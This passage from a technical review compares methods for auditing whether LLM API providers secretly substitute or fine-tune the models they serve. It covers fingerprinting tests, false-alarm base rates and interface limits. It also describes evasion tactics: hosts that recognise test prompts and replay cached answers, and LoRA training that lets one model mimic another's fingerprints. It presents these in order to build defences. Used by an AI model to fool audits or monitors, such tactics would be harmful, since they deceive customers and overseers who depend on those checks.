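Their own method, AgentProv, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar apps, and records which one it picks. A full test covers 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times. AgentProv raised only one false alarm in the 15 tests with added system prompts. Of nine commercial endpoints, it flagged two and MET flagged eight, but nobody outside the hosting companies knows which of the nine were different. AgentProv may be less suitable for detecting LoRA fine-tuning, because a small update could change a model's wording without changing its choice of tools. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on graded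 LoRA updates.

### Allowing for different settings

Hosts also choose temperatures, repetition penalties and other settings without telling their users. TokenRhythm Technologies, the company behind *API-TAIL* (2026), designed a test that allows for this. It needs the weights of the claimed model, which it uses to score each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the model's surprisal at that position. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The company set the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use.

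The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 commercial endpoints that the company classed as honest. The company relied on the providers' documentation and a short test of their settings, so some of the endpoints could still have been altered.

When the company calibrated MET for the same range of configurations and allowed it 200 requests, MET never detected a host that sent 10% of its requests to another model. *API-TAIL* reports detection rates of at least 69% in 13 of 16 such settings. In one of the other three, the host replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's answers with answers that the older Qwen3.6-27B gave on the developer's own platform, and the test never detected it. The test detected the same substitution 69% of the time when the older model's answers came from another provider. How a host serves a model can therefore hide a substitution as well as cause a false alarm.

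LoRA fine-tuning would probably be harder to detect than these substitutions. If the host applied a LoRA update to every request, fitting the temperature would absorb part of any shift common to all the answers. A few answers from an unrelated model stand out more.

### Alarms from hardware and software

A new GPU or new serving software could set off a false alarm for a tester looking for LoRA. The search for border inputs by Chauvin and colleagues provides some evidence of how often this could happen. If two providers served the same model in the same way, a border input on one should usually be a border input on the other. The search found that being a border input on one provider multiplied the odds of being one on the other by only 2.4. For two different models, the ratio was 1.07, where 1 would mean no relationship. Differences in hardware, software and numerical precision probably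 break many of the ties that make a prompt a border input, so moving a model to new machines could trigger the same alarm as fine-tuning it. The search also misses some ties by chance, which makes the link between providers look weaker than it is.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* similarly found that, for prompts that ask a model to choose from a list, a change of settings could make the test reject an unchanged model. The effect varied between models. Its test of five prompts and 250 requests can't distinguish a different model from the same model with a hidden prompt or an added search tool.

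None of these studies includes a commercial endpoint with a known LoRA update. A tester could rent an endpoint, monitor the original model for a few weeks to measure the false-positive rate under real serving conditions, and then load a LoRA update to see whether the detector flags it.

### Base rates

RESF's false-positive rates ranged from 0.01% to 1.52%, depending on the model and the number of fingerprints. The table shows how many false alarms such rates would cause in a year on one unchanged endpoint.

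| False-positive rate per test | Hourly tests | Daily tests | Weekly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 44 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | 131 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose an endpoint changes 0.86 times a year, the rate LT suggested, and the detector raises one alarm for each change. With hourly tests and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. A tester who watched 189 endpoints would get about 8,300 false alarms a year.

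LT avoided this problem by using a high threshold. Its 42.8 endpoint-years contain about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so even if all 37 alarms were false, only about one comparison in 10,000 would have raised a false alarm.

Repeating a suspicious test works better for small updates because it allows a lower threshold. A real change usually lasts, while random sampling usually doesn't cause two false alarms in a row. If the tester acts only after two consecutive alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.5% per test leaves about one false alarm every four or five years of hourly testing. A detector that catches 98.8% of updates in one test would still catch about 98% when both tests must raise an alarm.

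Repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by infrastructure changes, since a new GPU will still be there an hour later. Monitoring several models on the same host would help identify these false alarms. If many of the models change within the same hour, new hardware or software is a more likely cause than several separate LoRA updates.

Testing less often also reduces the cost. Hourly RESF checks with five fingerprints could take up to 4.4 million requests a year. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used for LT, this would cost about $315 per endpoint, compared with $13 for daily checks.

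### Limits set by the interface

LT works only on endpoints that return logprobs, which were 164 of the 710 reachable OpenRouter endpoints (23%) when Chauvin and colleagues checked. Providers can also restrict short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though it still accepted them through its own API. This is a minor obstacle, because at one request an hour, paying for 16 tokens instead of one would raise LT's annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

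B3IT can monitor more services. Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 one-token prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The share rose to 76% with 2,000 prompts, and to 78% when they included reasoning models. But only 66% to 69% of the endpoints had the five border inputs that B3IT normally uses. The sample excluded free endpoints, expensive endpoints and those that turned a one-letter prompt into more than ten tokens, so it may not represent commercial services as a whole.

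Reasoning models are also hard to monitor when the host hides their reasoning. B3IT reads the first token of the output, which for these models is the start of the reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't test two gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock because it didn't return their reasoning. RESF would have the same difficulty, because it stores probabilities for the first output token.

A hidden system prompt could also cause false alarms with RESF. The owner records the probabilities for an exact token sequence, and extra text before it may change them even if the weights are the same. The main experiments by Hu and colleagues vary the host's sampling settings but not its system prompt. To use RESF on a service with a hidden prompt, the owner would first have to record the fingerprints with that prompt in place.

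### Hosts that recognise the test

Hu and colleagues disguised their fingerprints with 100 tokens of ordinary text, which cut average perplexity from 5,729 to 32.19, compared with 21.67 for ordinary text alone. A host's filter strict enough to catch these prompts would probably also catch many from real users.

The disguise is less complete than this average suggests, because only 20 of the 120 tokens belong to the fingerprint. If the ordinary tokens keep their usual perplexity, those 20 would still have a perplexity of about 230. The disguised prompts are also six times as long, which raises the cost of each request.

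LT and B3IT use very short, harmless-looking prompts, but a provider might notice the same one arriving every hour, store the original answers and return those. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky for the provider, because customers could notice inconsistencies elsewhere and the discovery would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

Fine-tuning can also help one model pass as another in a fingerprinting audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) mentions GhostPrint, earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to do this. Wang and colleagues similarly used LoRA to train the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to copy the tool choices of the 7-billion-parameter version. The copy passed on the 48 probes it was trained on but failed on 12 new ones.

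New, secret prompts are therefore a useful defence. They are cheap with B3IT, since finding border inputs and recording the reference answers cost an average of $0.0045 per endpoint.

### Reference weights and cooperation from the host

A tester with a trusted copy of the weights can remove most of the randomness from the comparison. Token-DiFR, which Chauvin and colleagues describe briefly, compares the host's tokens with those from a trusted reference model that uses the same random seed or runs at temperature zero. The seed fixes the random numbers used to choose tokens.

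For example, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and answer "Yes" if it is below 0.60. If an update lowers the probability of "Yes" to 0.58, the answer changes only when the number falls between 0.58 and 0.60, which happens 2% of the time. If the original model always matched the reference exactly, a single mismatch would reveal the update, and 114 requests would give a 90% chance of seeing one. Without a shared seed, detecting the same shift takes about 5,000 requests. On a real service, rounding would cause some mismatches even without an update, so the tester would need more than 114 requests.

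The host still has to use the requested seed and a known sampling method, and customers of a closed model have no reference copy.

TOPLOC requires more cooperation, because the host has to supply evidence that a particular model produced each answer. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which converts similar data into similar short codes, so small rounding differences needn't make the check fail. Chauvin and colleagues report that TOPLOC takes much less computation than zkLLM, an earlier system that needs several minutes to generate a cryptographic proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. But a host that wants to hide a LoRA update can refuse to take part, so TOPLOC is useful mainly to customers who can make such evidence a condition of buying the service.
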